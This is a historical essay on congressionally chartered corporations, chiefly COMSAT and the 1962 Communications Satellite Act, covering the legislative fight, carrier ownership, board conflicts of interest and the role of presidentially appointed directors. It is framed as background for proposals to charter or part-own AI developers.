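# COMSAT and Other Chartered Corporations for Strategic Technologies, and What They Suggest for Governing AI Developers

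## Chartered companies and satellite communications before 1962

Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT) in 1962 to own and run the United States' part of a worldwide satellite system for telephone calls, data and television. Private investors held its shares, the President appointed three of its fifteen directors, and several federal agencies supervised its business. Its history bears on whether a company created by law can keep a strategic technology in private hands and still answer to the public. The economist Levin (1965) raised a version of this question in *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites*, while COMSAT was still getting started, when he asked whether the company could serve as a prototype wherever the government wanted to hand over a large investment in science. The question returned in 2025 and 2026 with proposals to charter, pool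 or part-own the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

COMSAT departed from the practice of its time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Quasi Government* (2011), a body that Congress set up for a public purpose before the 1960s was very likely an ordinary agency under ordinary administrative law. Government and business worked together, but the law kept them separate, partly to protect citizens from arbitrary power. After COMSAT, Congress mixed the two more freely, although it had chartered a bank with both public and private owners as early as 1791. Supporters of such hybrids judge them by results and think public and private management are much the same. Critics think the legal difference matters because it lets citizens know whom to hold responsible.

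### What a charter is

A congressional charter is a federal statute that establishes a corporation. According to *Congressional or Federal Charters* (Kosar 2013), a charter usually sets out the corporation's name, purposes, lifespan, governing structure and powers, along with the government's oversight powers. Most charters also grant ordinary business powers, such as making contracts, holding property, and suing and being sued.

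American states have general incorporation laws, which let anyone who files the right papers form a company on standard terms. The federal government has no such law, so Congress writes each charter separately and can include whatever terms it likes. The resulting corporations differ so much that officials sometimes disagree about whether one is part of the government. In March 2004, for example, the Justice Department declared the National Veterans Business Development Corporation part of the government, but Congress declared it private later that year.

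The delegates who drafted the Constitution in 1787 disagreed about whether the federal government should have the power to charter companies. Congress nevertheless chartered the first Bank of the United States in 1791, and the Supreme Court upheld the power in 1819. For most of the nineteenth century Congress chartered mainly local bodies in the District of Columbia, such as an orphan asylum, with an occasional national project such as the Union Pacific railroad in 1862. The two world wars and the Depression then led the government to create many federal corporations. Early charters often expired on a set date unless the legislature renewed them. Congress now usually grants "perpetual succession", which means that a corporation exists until a new law abolishes it, and Kosar notes that this seldom happens.

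### From agency to contractor

American organisations range from fully governmental to fully private. Agencies, such as the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), are at the governmental end. An agency belongs entirely to the United States. The President appoints its head with the Senate's consent, Congress funds it through appropriations, and Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), can examine its spending. Agencies must also follow general management laws, such as the Freedom of Information Act, unless Congress exempts them.

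Another form is the wholly owned government corporation, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). Congress created it in the *Tennessee Valley Authority Act of 1933* to improve navigation and control floods on the Tennessee River, and it became a large seller of electricity. The President, with the Senate's consent, originally appointed three directors, and Congress has since enlarged the board to nine. The TVA differs from an agency mainly in its finances. Its customers pay for its power, so it does not have to wait for an appropriation every year. It can also sue and be sued in its own name, so a contractor can sue and collect without waiting for Congress to vote the funds. GAO's auditors could examine its accounts, and since 1990 the corporation's inspector general or an outside firm has done the audit.

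In 1948 President Truman set out a test for when to use a government corporation: the programme should be mainly commercial, earn revenue, be at least potentially self-supporting, and involve many business dealings with the public. Congress has not kept to this test. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government Corporations* names several "corporations", including the Legal Services Corporation, that sell nothing and are funded by appropriations. Congress called them corporations largely to shield them from the central management agencies.

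In a mixed-ownership corporation, the government owns part of the stock and others own the rest. The second Bank of the United States is the most instructive early case, because Congress wrote so many controls into its 1816 charter. The government took 70,000 of the 350,000 shares, or $7 million of the $35 million in capital. Each year the President, with the Senate's consent, appointed five of the twenty-five directors, and only he could remove them. The private stockholders elected the other twenty under a voting scale that capped each holder at thirty votes.

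The Treasury Secretary could demand a statement of the Bank's finances as often as once a week and inspect the general accounts behind it, though not the accounts of individual customers. A committee of either house of Congress could examine the books at any time. If the Bank broke its charter, a court could declare the charter forfeit. The Bank also had to move public money around the country for free and pay the government $1.5 million for its privileges. In exchange, Congress promised to charter no competing bank outside the District of Columbia until 1836.

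The government had a good deal of control for a fifth of the shares, but the Bank's opponents were still not satisfied. Hill recounts in *The Second Bank of the United States* that they objected that the Bank lay too far beyond the reach of Congress, the President and the voters. Nicholas Biddle, who ran it from 1823, was an able administrator, but he refused to accept criticism and was willing to lend to friends while turning away people he liked less. The charter's end date and the government's deposits turned out to give President Andrew Jackson more power over the Bank than the five board seats did. He broke the Bank by vetoing the renewal of its charter in 1832 and then having the deposits moved to state banks, most of them by late 1833.

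The private company with a charter is further along the scale, and the government need not own any of it. Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from lenders so that they can lend again, had this form before 2008. Private shareholders owned it and elected most of the board. It raised its money from investors, private accountants audited it, and a federal regulator oversaw its finances. The government did not formally guarantee its debts, but lenders assumed that it would pay if necessary, so Fannie Mae borrowed cheaply and grew very large. After accounting scandals in 2003 and 2004, the Treasury placed Fannie Mae and its sister company Freddie Mac under government control in September 2008. By 2011 it had put $150 billion into the two, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the public bore some of the risk despite the private ownership. COMSAT also belongs in this category, since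 Congress defined it in its founding Act as a for-profit company and not a government agency.

A contractor can do research for the government without a charter. The Aerospace Corporation, for example, is a nonprofit company under California law that does research for the Air Force. It has no shareholders, chooses its own board, and gets its income from government contracts, so the government controls it through the terms of those contracts and by checking its costs. *The Communications Satellite Corporation* (Schrader, 1965) explained the form as an attempt to escape red tape while keeping profit out of certain kinds of research. Schrader, an Air Force lawyer, thought that a proper look at the company's purpose and organisation would still show it to be an instrument of the government. Critics of such research contractors say that a body whose survival depends on one customer may find it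 hard to give that customer unwelcome advice.

### The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945

Congress set standard financial rules for the government's own corporations in December 1945, when the war had left it with dozens of them. The Government Corporation Control Act, in full *An Act To provide for financial control of Government corporations* (1945), covered only the corporations it listed. It had about forty entries for wholly owned corporations, including the TVA, and a short list of mixed-ownership ones, such as the Federal Home Loan Banks. Each wholly owned corporation had to send the President a yearly "business-type" budget, forecasting its operations, borrowing and need for public money, which the President passed on to Congress. GAO audited both groups annually at the corporations' expense and reported to Congress any spending it judged unlawful. Most had to bank with the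 Treasury or a bank it accepted, and get Treasury approval for the terms of any bonds they sold to the public. The Act also barred federal officials from creating or acquiring a corporation to act as an arm of the government unless Congress had specifically authorised it.

Mixed-ownership corporations did not have to submit an annual budget to the President, and GAO audited them only for periods when public capital was invested in them. The rules on banking and bonds also lapsed once the government had withdrawn all its capital. The Act did not cover a company that had never had public capital and that Congress had never listed, so Congress had to write any public control it wanted over such a company into that company's own law.

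The lists have changed many times. The current version, in the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, has sixteen wholly owned and ten mixed-ownership entries, one of them for a corporation that dissolved in 1996. The Bureau of the Budget, the President's budget office, once had a separate staff to supervise government corporations. The Congressional Research Service found that this work declined during the 1960s and had almost ended by some point in the 1970s. The executive branch was therefore losing the people who understood hybrids when Congress was starting to experiment with them.

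### Satellites, ground stations and rockets

A telephone call sent by satellite travels over ordinary lines to a ground station, which beams it up to the satellite. The satellite relays it to a ground station in another country, which feeds it into the local network. Levin pointed out that these links have to work together technically but do not need the same owner. One company could own the satellites, others the ground stations, and others the lines to people's homes. He called the satellite system a "common carrier's common carrier". A common carrier is a communications company that must serve all customers on regulated terms, and the satellite company's customers would mostly be carriers themselves.

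Satellites were attractive because they promised to carry far more calls than cables. The first transatlantic telephone cable, laid in 1956, carried 36 calls at a time and cost $30 million to $50 million. Shortly before, John Pierce, an engineer at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, had estimated that a satellite might carry 1,000, and wondered whether it would be worth a billion dollars. Whalen's *Communications Satellites*, a history written for NASA, describes the designs that engineers had to choose between. The simplest, a "mirror", only reflected signals back to earth. A "repeater" amplified them first, which gave much better quality, and it became the basis of the commercial systems.

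Engineers also had to choose an orbit. A satellite at medium altitude, around 4,000 miles up, moves across the sky and is visible from both ends of a call only part of the time. Continuous service therefore requires dozens of satellites, and antennas that track one after another. A satellite in geosynchronous orbit, more than 20,000 miles above the equator, circles the earth once every 24 hours, in step with the earth's rotation, and so appears to stand still. Three of these satellites can serve most of the world, as the writer Arthur C. Clarke had described in 1945, but they are harder to launch, and a signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up and back down.

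In the early 1960s nobody knew which orbit communications satellites would end up using. The Defense Department cancelled its geosynchronous project, Advent, in 1962 after delays and cost overruns. Many observers thought this was the end of geosynchronous satellites, but they were proved wrong within three years. The choice of orbit mattered more than most engineering choices because nobody could repair or modify a satellite after launch. It also affected ownership, because a system in lower orbits needed dozens of satellites rather than three. That required far more capital, which favoured the largest companies.

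Ground stations were expensive as well. Early satellites transmitted with as little as one watt, so a station needed a dish about 100 feet across and an amplifier cooled to very low temperatures, at a cost of up to $10 million in 1960 dollars. A worldwide system also needed stations in other countries, connected to their telephone networks, so an American company could not build it alone, however much money it had.

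Whoever owned the satellites would depend on the government for every launch, because the rockets were converted military missiles. The Delta, which launched all of the early communications satellites, was a Thor ballistic missile with an added upper stage. AT&T built its experimental satellite, Telstar, at its own expense, but still had to pay NASA to launch it. This dependence gave the government more influence over the industry than any board seat could. It also raised the question of price. Levin wondered whether the government would charge the full cost of a launch, including a share of what it had spent developing the rocket, or something less.

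### AT&T's position in 1960

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) dominated the domestic telephone business and, according to Levin, had a virtual monopoly of overseas voice traffic. Eight other American carriers worked internationally, but they were largely confined to "record" traffic, such as telegrams and other written messages. They competed with one another but depended on AT&T, their main rival, because they sent some of their traffic through cable space leased from it. AT&T's lead came partly from good engineering and partly from the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had kept the record carriers out of nearly all international telephony.

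Message counts understate the strength of AT&T's position. In 1961 telegrams made up nine-tenths of America's overseas messages, while telephone calls brought in a little over two-fifths of the revenue. But a telephone channel takes up 22 times the bandwidth of a telegraph channel, and by Levin's figures calls accounted for more than nine-tenths of the channel capacity that international traffic required. Because a satellite operator would be selling capacity, AT&T would be its biggest customer on any plausible forecast.

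AT&T also owned the undersea cables with which a satellite would compete. If it had controlled both, it could have run them as one efficient network, or it could have held back satellites to protect its investment in cables. An independent satellite owner would have had no cables to protect, but it would have had to sell most of its service to AT&T, which could send the same calls by cable. In 1960 AT&T asked the FCC for permission to launch an experimental satellite, with a working system to follow quickly. The request surprised the government, which had no policy for answering it.

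## The fight over the Communications Satellite Act, 1960 to 1962

The Eisenhower administration was content to let AT&T go ahead. It left President Kennedy a budget in 1961 with no government money for communications satellite research, and counted on a private company to spend $10 million instead. Edward Welsh ran the staff of the National Aeronautics and Space Council, which advised the President on space policy. He recalled in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Edward C. Welsh* (1984) that the company was fairly clearly going to be AT&T. He thought this would create a monopoly before anyone had decided how to regulate it. In March 1961 he recommended that the government spend the $10 million itself, and in May Kennedy asked Congress for $50 million more.

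Competition with the Soviet Union made a satellite policy urgent. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote in April 1961 that communications satellites offered the "greatest promise in capturing the initiative in space from the USSR". In July, after a review of about five weeks, Kennedy announced a policy that favoured private ownership on certain conditions. *An Exploration of the Communications Satellite Corporation* (Smith, 1968) lists them: the owners would have to serve the whole world, including unprofitable places, give all authorised carriers fair access, buy equipment competitively and pass savings on to callers. The policy did not specify who the owners should be, and the government and Congress argued about that for the next thirteen months.

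### Three designs

The FCC saw a satellite as one more way to carry calls, like a cable, and in 1961 it asked the international carriers to plan a joint company. In October they proposed one in which AT&T would invest $50 million and the others less. Each company that invested more than $500,000 would have two directors, the smaller investors would share one, and the government would name three. The joint company would make no profit, but the carriers would add their investment to their "rate base", the capital on which the FCC allowed them to earn a return from their customers.

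Senator Robert Kerr of Oklahoma, who chaired the Senate's space committee, introduced a bill along these lines on 11 January 1962. By Smith's account, it would have raised $500 million by selling 5,000 shares at $100,000 each, only to carriers. The FCC's chairman, Newton Minow, supported carrier ownership. He argued that the carriers already had the experience and knew what international customers needed. They could also average the high early cost of satellites with the cost of their older equipment, whereas a new company would have to recover it all from its first few customers.

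The trouble with Kerr's design was AT&T's size. AT&T controlled about 80 per cent of American international communications and expected to supply about the same share of the capital. Critics feared that it would buy satellites at high prices from its own manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, and then use those prices to justify higher rates. The FCC was poorly placed to prevent this, since it had too few staff and for that reason had never investigated international rates before 1960. Asher Ende, who worked at the FCC, insisted in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Asher Ende* (1985) that the agency had no great love for AT&T. But he conceded that private ownership meant, in practice, ownership by AT&T, because the other international carriers together had less than one per cent of its resources.

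Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, the Senate's leading opponent of monopolies, wanted the government to own the system. His bill of 26 February proposed a Communications Satellite Authority. The President would appoint its nine directors, four from government and five from private industry. The Authority would raise $500 million in bonds, repay them only from its earnings, and lease channels to the carriers. This closely resembled the TVA. Levin also describes a version closer to the Atomic Energy Commission, in which the government would have kept title to the satellites and paid contractors to run them.

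Kefauver argued that the public had already paid for most of the technology, and that under any plan the government would have to launch the satellites, supervise dealings with foreign countries and regulate the rates, so it might as well own the system. Senator Wayne Morse of Oregon added that a company run for profit would not serve poor countries at a loss, and doubted that regulation could make it do so. If the system had to be private, Kefauver's side wanted the government to open its research to every company and let them compete, according to his staff director, Bernard Fensterwald, in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Bernard Fensterwald* (1985).

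Kennedy sent Congress his own bill on 7 February. In his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1962), he granted that the carriers' point about the rate base had some merit. But he called the system "a government-created monopoly" and said the government could not in good conscience reserve its ownership for a few existing companies. His bill offered voting shares to the public and a separate class of non-voting shares to the carriers, who could add those to their rate base. No investor could hold more than a quarter of the outstanding voting shares or vote for more than two directors. The bill also gave the government closer control over rates and purchasing than Kerr's did. Welsh, who drafted it, believed that private companies should do whatever they could do in the public interest, and that Congress would have rejected a government corporation anyway.

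In July 1961, the research firm United Research had suggested that the government own the system until it was working, with the option of bringing in private investors later. This would have let the government find out what the system was worth before giving up any of it, but none of the three bills included the idea.

### What the departments wanted

The Justice Department objected most strongly to ownership by the carriers. Lee Loevinger, who headed its Antitrust Division, told Congress that no single company should be able to dominate the system through ownership or patents. He wanted every carrier to have fair access, every manufacturer to have a chance to sell equipment, and every interested company to have the results of publicly funded research. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Lee Loevinger* (1985), he said he suspected that he had then shared the usual view among antitrust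 lawyers that regulating monopolies was "something between ineffective and sham". That view helps explain why the department wanted safeguards in the company's ownership and would not rely on the FCC.

Assistant Secretary of Defense John Rubel testified that how the system operated mattered more to his department than who owned it. The armed forces would be among its largest users, but for security they would probably need some satellites of their own. The State Department could accept a private company as long as the company responded to public policy. Its witness, Philip Farley, expected the department to work through the FCC, as it already did with the carriers. According to Welsh, NASA sided with the FCC in recommending that only carriers own the company.

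### The compromise of spring 1962

To win over Kerr and the carriers, the administration cut the price of a share from $1,000 to $100, let carriers own ground stations, narrowed the President's power to intervene, and reduced the State Department's role from negotiating with foreign governments to giving advice. The carriers could now buy up to half of the voting shares, and the President would appoint three of the directors. Kerr called the result a compromise "with which no one is entirely satisfied", but he expected no united opposition to it.

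Later accounts differ on who thought of the mixed scheme. Schrader, citing a *New York Times Magazine* article of March 1965, credited Nicholas Katzenbach, the Justice Department lawyer who handled the bill. Loevinger remembered thinking of presidential directors when the Senate was close to an impasse and suggesting the idea to Katzenbach. Both accounts could be true, because Katzenbach could have worked his colleague's suggestion into a larger scheme.

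Welsh instead said that Kerr insisted on the presidential directors, although Kerr had objected angrily to having the head of the company report to the White House. Welsh testified against the directors because he thought they would make people wonder whether the company was really private. The administration gave in, since it could hardly argue that the President should not appoint anyone. The carriers' plan of October 1961, on which Kerr had based his bill, already included three directors named by the government. Welsh's account of where the directors came from is therefore more likely, though Katzenbach may still have put the whole bargain together. Loevinger himself doubted that most people could accurately recall what they had thought at the time.

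### Through Congress

The House passed the amended bill, H.R. 11040, on 3 May by 354 votes to 9, according to the roll-call database Voteview. The Senate took three months longer. Its Commerce Committee held hearings in April on the amended bill and the proposal for a public authority, and floor debate began in mid-June. According to *Turning Point*, a short official history by the U.S. Senate, ten Democratic senators were determined to stop the bill.

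The bill's opponents did not have the votes to defeat it, so they used a filibuster. Senate rules let a member speak for as long as he liked, so a small group could prevent a vote by taking turns. Southern senators had used the tactic mainly against civil rights bills, and liberals such as Morse had long condemned it. Russell Long of Louisiana, a veteran of many filibusters, had to teach the others the procedure. The opponents also proposed more than 200 amendments.

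The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held its own hearings from 3 to 9 August. On 11 August, Majority Leader Mike Mansfield filed a motion for cloture, which ends debate if two-thirds of the senators voting agree. The motion passed on 14 August by 63 votes to 27, three more than it needed. *Time* magazine's *The Congress* reported that no cloture vote had succeeded since 1927. The outcome depended on Southern senators, most of whom opposed the filibustering liberals but also opposed any limit on debate. Their leader, Richard Russell of Georgia, voted against cloture but did not press his followers to join him.

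Each senator then had one hour left to speak, and the Senate quickly defeated the opponents' amendments. It tabled several, which kills an amendment without a direct vote.

| Date in 1962 | Chamber | Question | For–against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May | House | Pass the bill | 354–9 | Voteview |
| 13 August | Senate | Have the State Department conduct or supervise all foreign agreements | 19–56 | Voteview |
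| 14 August | Senate | End debate | 63–27 | U.S. Senate |
| 14 August | Senate | Table an amendment to keep the system in government ownership | 74–15 | Voteview |
| 15 August | Senate | Table an amendment to create a Communications Satellite Authority | 73–13 | Voteview |
| 16 August | Senate | Table Kefauver's substitute, a Space Communications Commission | 64–11 | Voteview |
| 17 August | Senate | Pass the bill | 66–11 | Welsh |
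| 27 August | House | Accept the Senate's changes | 372–10 | Voteview |

Fensterwald believed that the opponents had come within days of winning. He remembered several failed cloture votes and a deadline of 30 June, after which other urgent laws would have lapsed, forcing the administration to give up. The Senate's official list has only one cloture motion on the bill, the one that succeeded in August. The filibuster nearly survived that vote, but public ownership never had more than fifteen supporters in the votes above. Many of the 27 senators who voted against cloture were defending unlimited debate and had no objection to the company.

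### Who had paid for the technology?

The filibusterers' main charge was that the bill gave publicly funded research to a private monopoly, above all to AT&T. Kefauver and Representative William Fitts Ryan of New York said taxpayers had funded 90 per cent of the country's space communications capability. According to Smith, they took the figure from Welsh, who had drafted the administration's bill. Schrader also reported the argument that taxpayers had already financed almost everything a working system would need.

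Whalen came to nearly the opposite conclusion in a book on the industry's early years. According to its publisher, Penguin Random House, he found that AT&T and Hughes Aircraft had privately developed most of the satellite technology, and that a market for it existed before the government stepped in. He thinks AT&T lost out because of the government's intervention, and that it would otherwise have launched a commercial system in low orbit during the 1960s.

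Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counted. The government had paid to develop the rockets, and including them makes a very high public share plausible. Funding for the satellites was more mixed. AT&T paid for Telstar, while NASA paid for Relay, a similar satellite built by RCA. Hughes did a good deal of research on its own on high-orbit satellites before NASA gave it a contract to develop one. Smith notes that AT&T's proposed $170 million research programme also assumed government support.

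Whalen's claim about the market is harder to accept. Levin found wide agreement in 1962 that commercial motives alone would not produce the investment needed for a global system within a decade. Forecasts for the business varied widely. One space scientist told the FCC that it would be worth $100 billion by 1980, while Leland Johnson of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, thought it might not make a profit until 1970. Loevinger recalled giving Congress a traffic forecast that had an extra zero. He tried to correct it, but people kept using the wrong figure throughout the debates.

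The charge of a giveaway was therefore weak for the satellites but stronger for the rockets. COMSAT would have to pay NASA for each launch, but Congress did not settle whether the price would cover any of the rockets' development costs. If it did not, the company would receive a large subsidy. AT&T had to share the business with public investors and its own competitors, so the act was not simply a gift to AT&T.

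The opponents had a stronger argument about monopoly. Kennedy had used the word himself, and nobody expected a second system soon. Levin explains that a 1960 plan for twenty satellites would have provided about 7,800 voice channels by 1970, when even generous forecasts put demand at 4,650. A single system would therefore have had spare capacity, and its high cost would have deterred competitors. Fensterwald replied that satellites did not require a monopoly in the way that a railway line might, because regulators could assign different orbits and frequencies to different companies. Levin agreed that the barriers to competition would not last. He thought Congress could have chosen a more competitive arrangement if it had been willing to wait, so the monopoly was partly a result of the rush to beat the Soviet Union.

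### What the Act said

Kennedy signed the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* on 31 August 1962. The Act made it national policy to set up a commercial satellite system with other countries "as expeditiously as practicable". The system was to serve poorer countries as well as rich ones, lower the price of calls, and contribute to world peace and understanding. A private corporation would own the American part, and it had to give authorised users equal access and help strengthen competition. In his *Remarks Upon Signing the Communications Satellite Act* (1962), Kennedy promised that no single company or group would be able to dominate the corporation.

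The Act authorised a profit-making corporation that would not be "an agency or establishment" of the government. The ordinary company law of the District of Columbia applied to it except where the Act said otherwise. Congress still gave four parts of the government continuing duties towards the company.

- The President had to keep the whole programme under review, coordinate the agencies, and supervise the company's relations with foreign governments so that they fitted American foreign policy. He also had to make sure that the government could use the system, unless it needed a separate one.
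- NASA had to launch the satellites on request and at the company's expense, advise the FCC on technical matters, and cooperate in research as far as NASA judged to be in the public interest.
- The FCC had to ensure competitive purchasing and fair access, regulate rates, license ground stations, and approve the system's technical design. The company also needed its permission to borrow money, and to issue any shares beyond the first offering.
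- The State Department had to advise the company on foreign policy whenever it negotiated abroad, and the company had to keep the department informed. The Secretary of State could also declare that service to a particular foreign place was in the national interest, and the FCC then had to start proceedings to require it.

The FCC's duties went well beyond its normal supervision of carriers. Schrader thought that the agency's control over the company's finances and operations might eventually lead a court to doubt that COMSAT was private. The Act also let the Attorney General ask a federal court to stop the company if it acted against the Act's purposes or merely threatened to break one of its provisions. The company, the President and the FCC each had to report to Congress every year.

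Those purposes were broad and sometimes conflicted. Ende, who had to help apply the Act at the FCC, called it "a monstrosity" and blamed it for about seventy per cent of the problems that followed. The Act required the FCC to lower the price of calls and also to extend service to countries where traffic would be light and costly. It called for more competition but created a company that would at first be the only one in the field. It allowed COMSAT to deal with "authorized users" without defining them or specifying who would authorise them. On ground stations, Congress told the FCC to license either the company or the carriers, "without preference to either". The carriers and the administration had settled their differences by leaving such questions open, and the FCC had to answer them later.

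Congress reserved the right to "repeal, alter, or amend" the Act at any time, and it set no expiration date for COMSAT's charter. Congress had promised the second Bank of the United States protection from new rivals, but it made no such promise to COMSAT, and the Act expressly allowed additional satellite systems if the national interest required them.

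## COMSAT's owners and presidentially appointed directors in practice

The President appointed three of COMSAT's directors, but the government held no shares in the company. Its "mixed ownership" meant that communications carriers bought half of the shares and other investors bought the rest. The government therefore had no vote at shareholders' meetings and no claim on the profits, and the three directors were its only presence inside the company.

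### The share offering of 1964

In 1962 Kennedy appointed a group of incorporators to set up the company and act as its board until the shareholders could elect one. In June 1964 COMSAT raised $200 million by selling 10 million shares at $20 each. David Melamed, its first corporate secretary, wrote the prospectus. He explained in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with David Melamed* (1985) that COMSAT had not yet chosen an orbit, so the sum had to cover the more expensive medium-altitude system. COMSAT ended up using geosynchronous satellites, which left it with far more money than it needed.

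Ted Westfall joined COMSAT's board for International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT), a carrier of international telegrams and telex messages. He thought half of COMSAT's capital would have been enough. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Ted Westfall* (1985), he said he had proposed returning the other half to the shareholders to keep the management out of businesses it was not qualified to run. No other director supported him.

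In the 1962 Act, Congress limited the carriers to half of the voting shares. Any other shareholder, or group acting together, could own no more than 10 per cent, and foreign investors could own no more than a fifth of the shares outside the carriers' half. Carriers could not add their voting shares to their rate base.

The Act set no limit for an individual carrier, and Schrader pointed out that two large carriers might fill all six of the carriers' seats. The FCC had some power to prevent this, because it decided which carriers could buy shares and could order one carrier to sell part of its holding to another.

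Westfall remembered that ITT bought about 21 per cent. He probably meant 21 per cent of the carriers' half, because an interviewer for the COMSAT History Project put ITT's holding at about 1,050,000 shares, or 10.5 per cent of the whole company. AT&T had the most influence of any carrier, with three directors, the maximum the Act allowed one carrier to vote for.

### What three votes in fifteen could do

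The carriers elected six directors, the other shareholders elected six, and the President appointed three. Voting was cumulative, so shareholders could put all their votes on a few candidates, and a large minority could be sure of some seats. AT&T had three of the carriers' six seats, ITT had two, and the smaller carriers shared one, filled by a director from Hawaiian Telephone. To be certain of three seats, a carrier needed just over three-sevenths of the carriers' shares, or about 21 per cent of the whole company, so AT&T probably held at least roughly that much.

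Schrader expected the President's three directors to hold the balance of power on the full board of fifteen. The Act gave them no veto, and they could not stop anything that eight of the other twelve directors supported. They could decide the outcome only if the carriers' six directors and the other shareholders' six directors disagreed. If those groups split six against six, two of the President's directors could give either side the eight votes needed for a majority.

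The President's directors also lost the balance of power whenever the carriers' directors abstained because of a conflict of interest. That left nine directors, and the six elected by public shareholders could outvote the President's three. This could happen on the questions where the carriers' interests differed most from COMSAT's.

The public shareholders' directors were also closer to management than their title suggests. Jerome Breslow, who joined COMSAT in 1966 and became corporate secretary in 1979, said in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Jerome Breslow* (1984) that management proposed candidates for these seats but let the carriers choose their own directors. By 1984 the company had more than 65,000 shareholders, and the 10 per cent limit on holdings kept any of them from becoming large enough to challenge management alone.

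At the first election, Fred Fisher, an investor from Philadelphia, tried to reach the other shareholders. He argued that COMSAT's special legal status obliged it to help him do so, just as it sent out material for its own candidates. Melamed recalled that a federal court refused to stop the meeting, and Fisher lost.

### Owners who were also customers and competitors

Breslow described the carriers on the board as "the primary competitors, the primary customers and the primary owners". They gained as shareholders if COMSAT charged more, but as customers if it charged less. Because they also owned cables, they had reason to want it to stay small.

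Congress had built this conflict into the company, so COMSAT could only try to manage it. The board set up a Committee on Contracts with Affiliated Persons, which checked whether deals with shareholders such as AT&T were fair to the others. Carrier directors also abstained when their employers had a stake in a decision. Melamed thought they behaved entirely correctly. Westfall said there was "no question" that the arrangement was a conflict of interest, but that he left the room when the board discussed such matters.

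A carrier could still influence COMSAT's board when its directors abstained, because it was also a customer. Joseph Charyk, COMSAT's president, gave an example in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Joseph V. Charyk* (1986). When the company wanted to offer satellite service inside the United States, the carrier directors took no part in discussing exactly how to do so. The rest of the board was still cautious, because AT&T was COMSAT's biggest international customer and nobody wanted to antagonise it.

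David Acheson, the company's general counsel from 1967 to 1974, recalled the same caution in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with David C. Acheson* (1985). When AT&T asked the FCC to approve another transatlantic cable, COMSAT's lawyers wanted to oppose it. They first had to persuade Charyk and the chairman, James McCormack, who feared losing AT&T's domestic business. AT&T could therefore influence COMSAT without using its board seats.

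ITT objected more openly, both to COMSAT's attempts to sell directly to ITT's customers and to its encouraging Latin American governments to build ground stations where ITT already ran the international service. Acheson recalled that Westfall and ITT's other director, Eugene Black, made speeches about these disputes at board meetings while AT&T's directors sat silent. This fits poorly with Westfall's claim that he always left the room. He may have left for some disputes and stayed for others, but Acheson's account suggests that the directors abstained less consistently than they remembered.

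Carrier ownership also had advantages, at least at first. European telephone authorities doubted that the new company was serious, and Breslow had heard from Charyk that AT&T's support helped convince them. AT&T also agreed to divide its traffic equally between cables and satellites, which Westfall considered the most important thing that happened to COMSAT in those years. However, James Dingman of AT&T signed the letter of support before he joined COMSAT's board. Westfall thought AT&T helped because it had a monopoly of its own to defend and did not want to be seen opposing satellites. Later, by Acheson's account, AT&T used its European connections to win support for more cables.

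Westfall could do more about COMSAT's costs after he left the board. ITT was a part-owner of some of the ground stations that COMSAT managed, and Westfall thought they had too many staff. As a director he had avoided the subject because of his conflict of interest, but after leaving he used ITT's power as a co-owner to withhold approval of the stations' operating budget. He then toured the stations with COMSAT's chief operating officer and found de-icing equipment in Puerto Rico, where by his account the temperature had never fallen below 60°F. The two men then cut the budget.

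### How the carriers left

ITT sold its shares in two stages in the late 1960s. Westfall had recommended selling because ITT had no say in the policies that mattered to it, and because he could talk to COMSAT's management just as easily from outside. Westfall remembered a sale price of about $60 a share and Acheson remembered $81, either of which was at least three times what ITT had paid.

The sale made the board unrepresentative, because the Act still gave the carriers six seats however few shares they held. At COMSAT's request, Congress changed this in March 1969 with *Public Law 91-3* (1969). After that, as the carriers' share of the stock fell, they lost seats to the other shareholders.

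| Carriers' share of voting stock | Carrier directors | Other shareholders' directors | Presidential directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% or more | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 40% to under 45% | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 35% to under 40% | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 25% to under 35% | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 15% to under 25% | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 8% to under 15% | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| Under 8% | 0 | 12 | 3 |

The amendment kept the President's three seats but made them less powerful. Once the carriers held less than 40 per cent of the stock, the other shareholders had at least eight directors, a majority of the full board. ITT's departure was enough to cause this, since without its 10.5 per cent the carriers could hold at most 39.5 per cent. The presidential directors could no longer decide a dispute between these two groups, because the other shareholders' directors could win without them.

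AT&T remained a COMSAT shareholder until 1973. The FCC had come to think that AT&T's relationship with COMSAT was too tangled to regulate, and by Acheson's account COMSAT's management quietly encouraged the agency to press AT&T to leave. In December 1972, as part of its decision on domestic satellites, the FCC made AT&T choose between keeping its shares and being free to do more than lease satellites from COMSAT, and AT&T decided to sell.

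AT&T would sell its COMSAT shares in June, a month after the carriers elected directors for the coming year. It therefore nominated three people whom COMSAT's management had proposed, and the company told shareholders about the arrangement. The board's conflict rules and the President's directors had not been able to remove the carriers' main conflict of interest. It ended because a regulator offered AT&T a choice that made its shares a burden.

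### The President's directors

President Johnson made the first appointments in 1964. According to Breslow, he wanted the country's biggest businessman, its biggest labour leader and a leading educator. He chose Frederic Donner, the head of General Motors; George Meany, the head of the AFL-CIO trade union federation; and Clark Kerr, the president of the University of California. Kerr attended only one meeting, because the university's governing body met on the same day as COMSAT's board and neither would change its date. William Hagerty, another educator, replaced him.

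Donner and Meany stayed for more than a decade, but later Presidents were slow to fill the other seat. It fell vacant in 1974, and the Senate had still not confirmed President Ford's nominee, Edward David, when Ford left office in January 1977. Donner retired that month, leaving two of the three presidential seats empty until March 1979. The White House does not seem to have followed the company closely either. A press release from the White House (1975) announcing Donner's reappointment still described a board with six carrier directors, six years after Congress had changed the rule and two years after AT&T had sold its shares.

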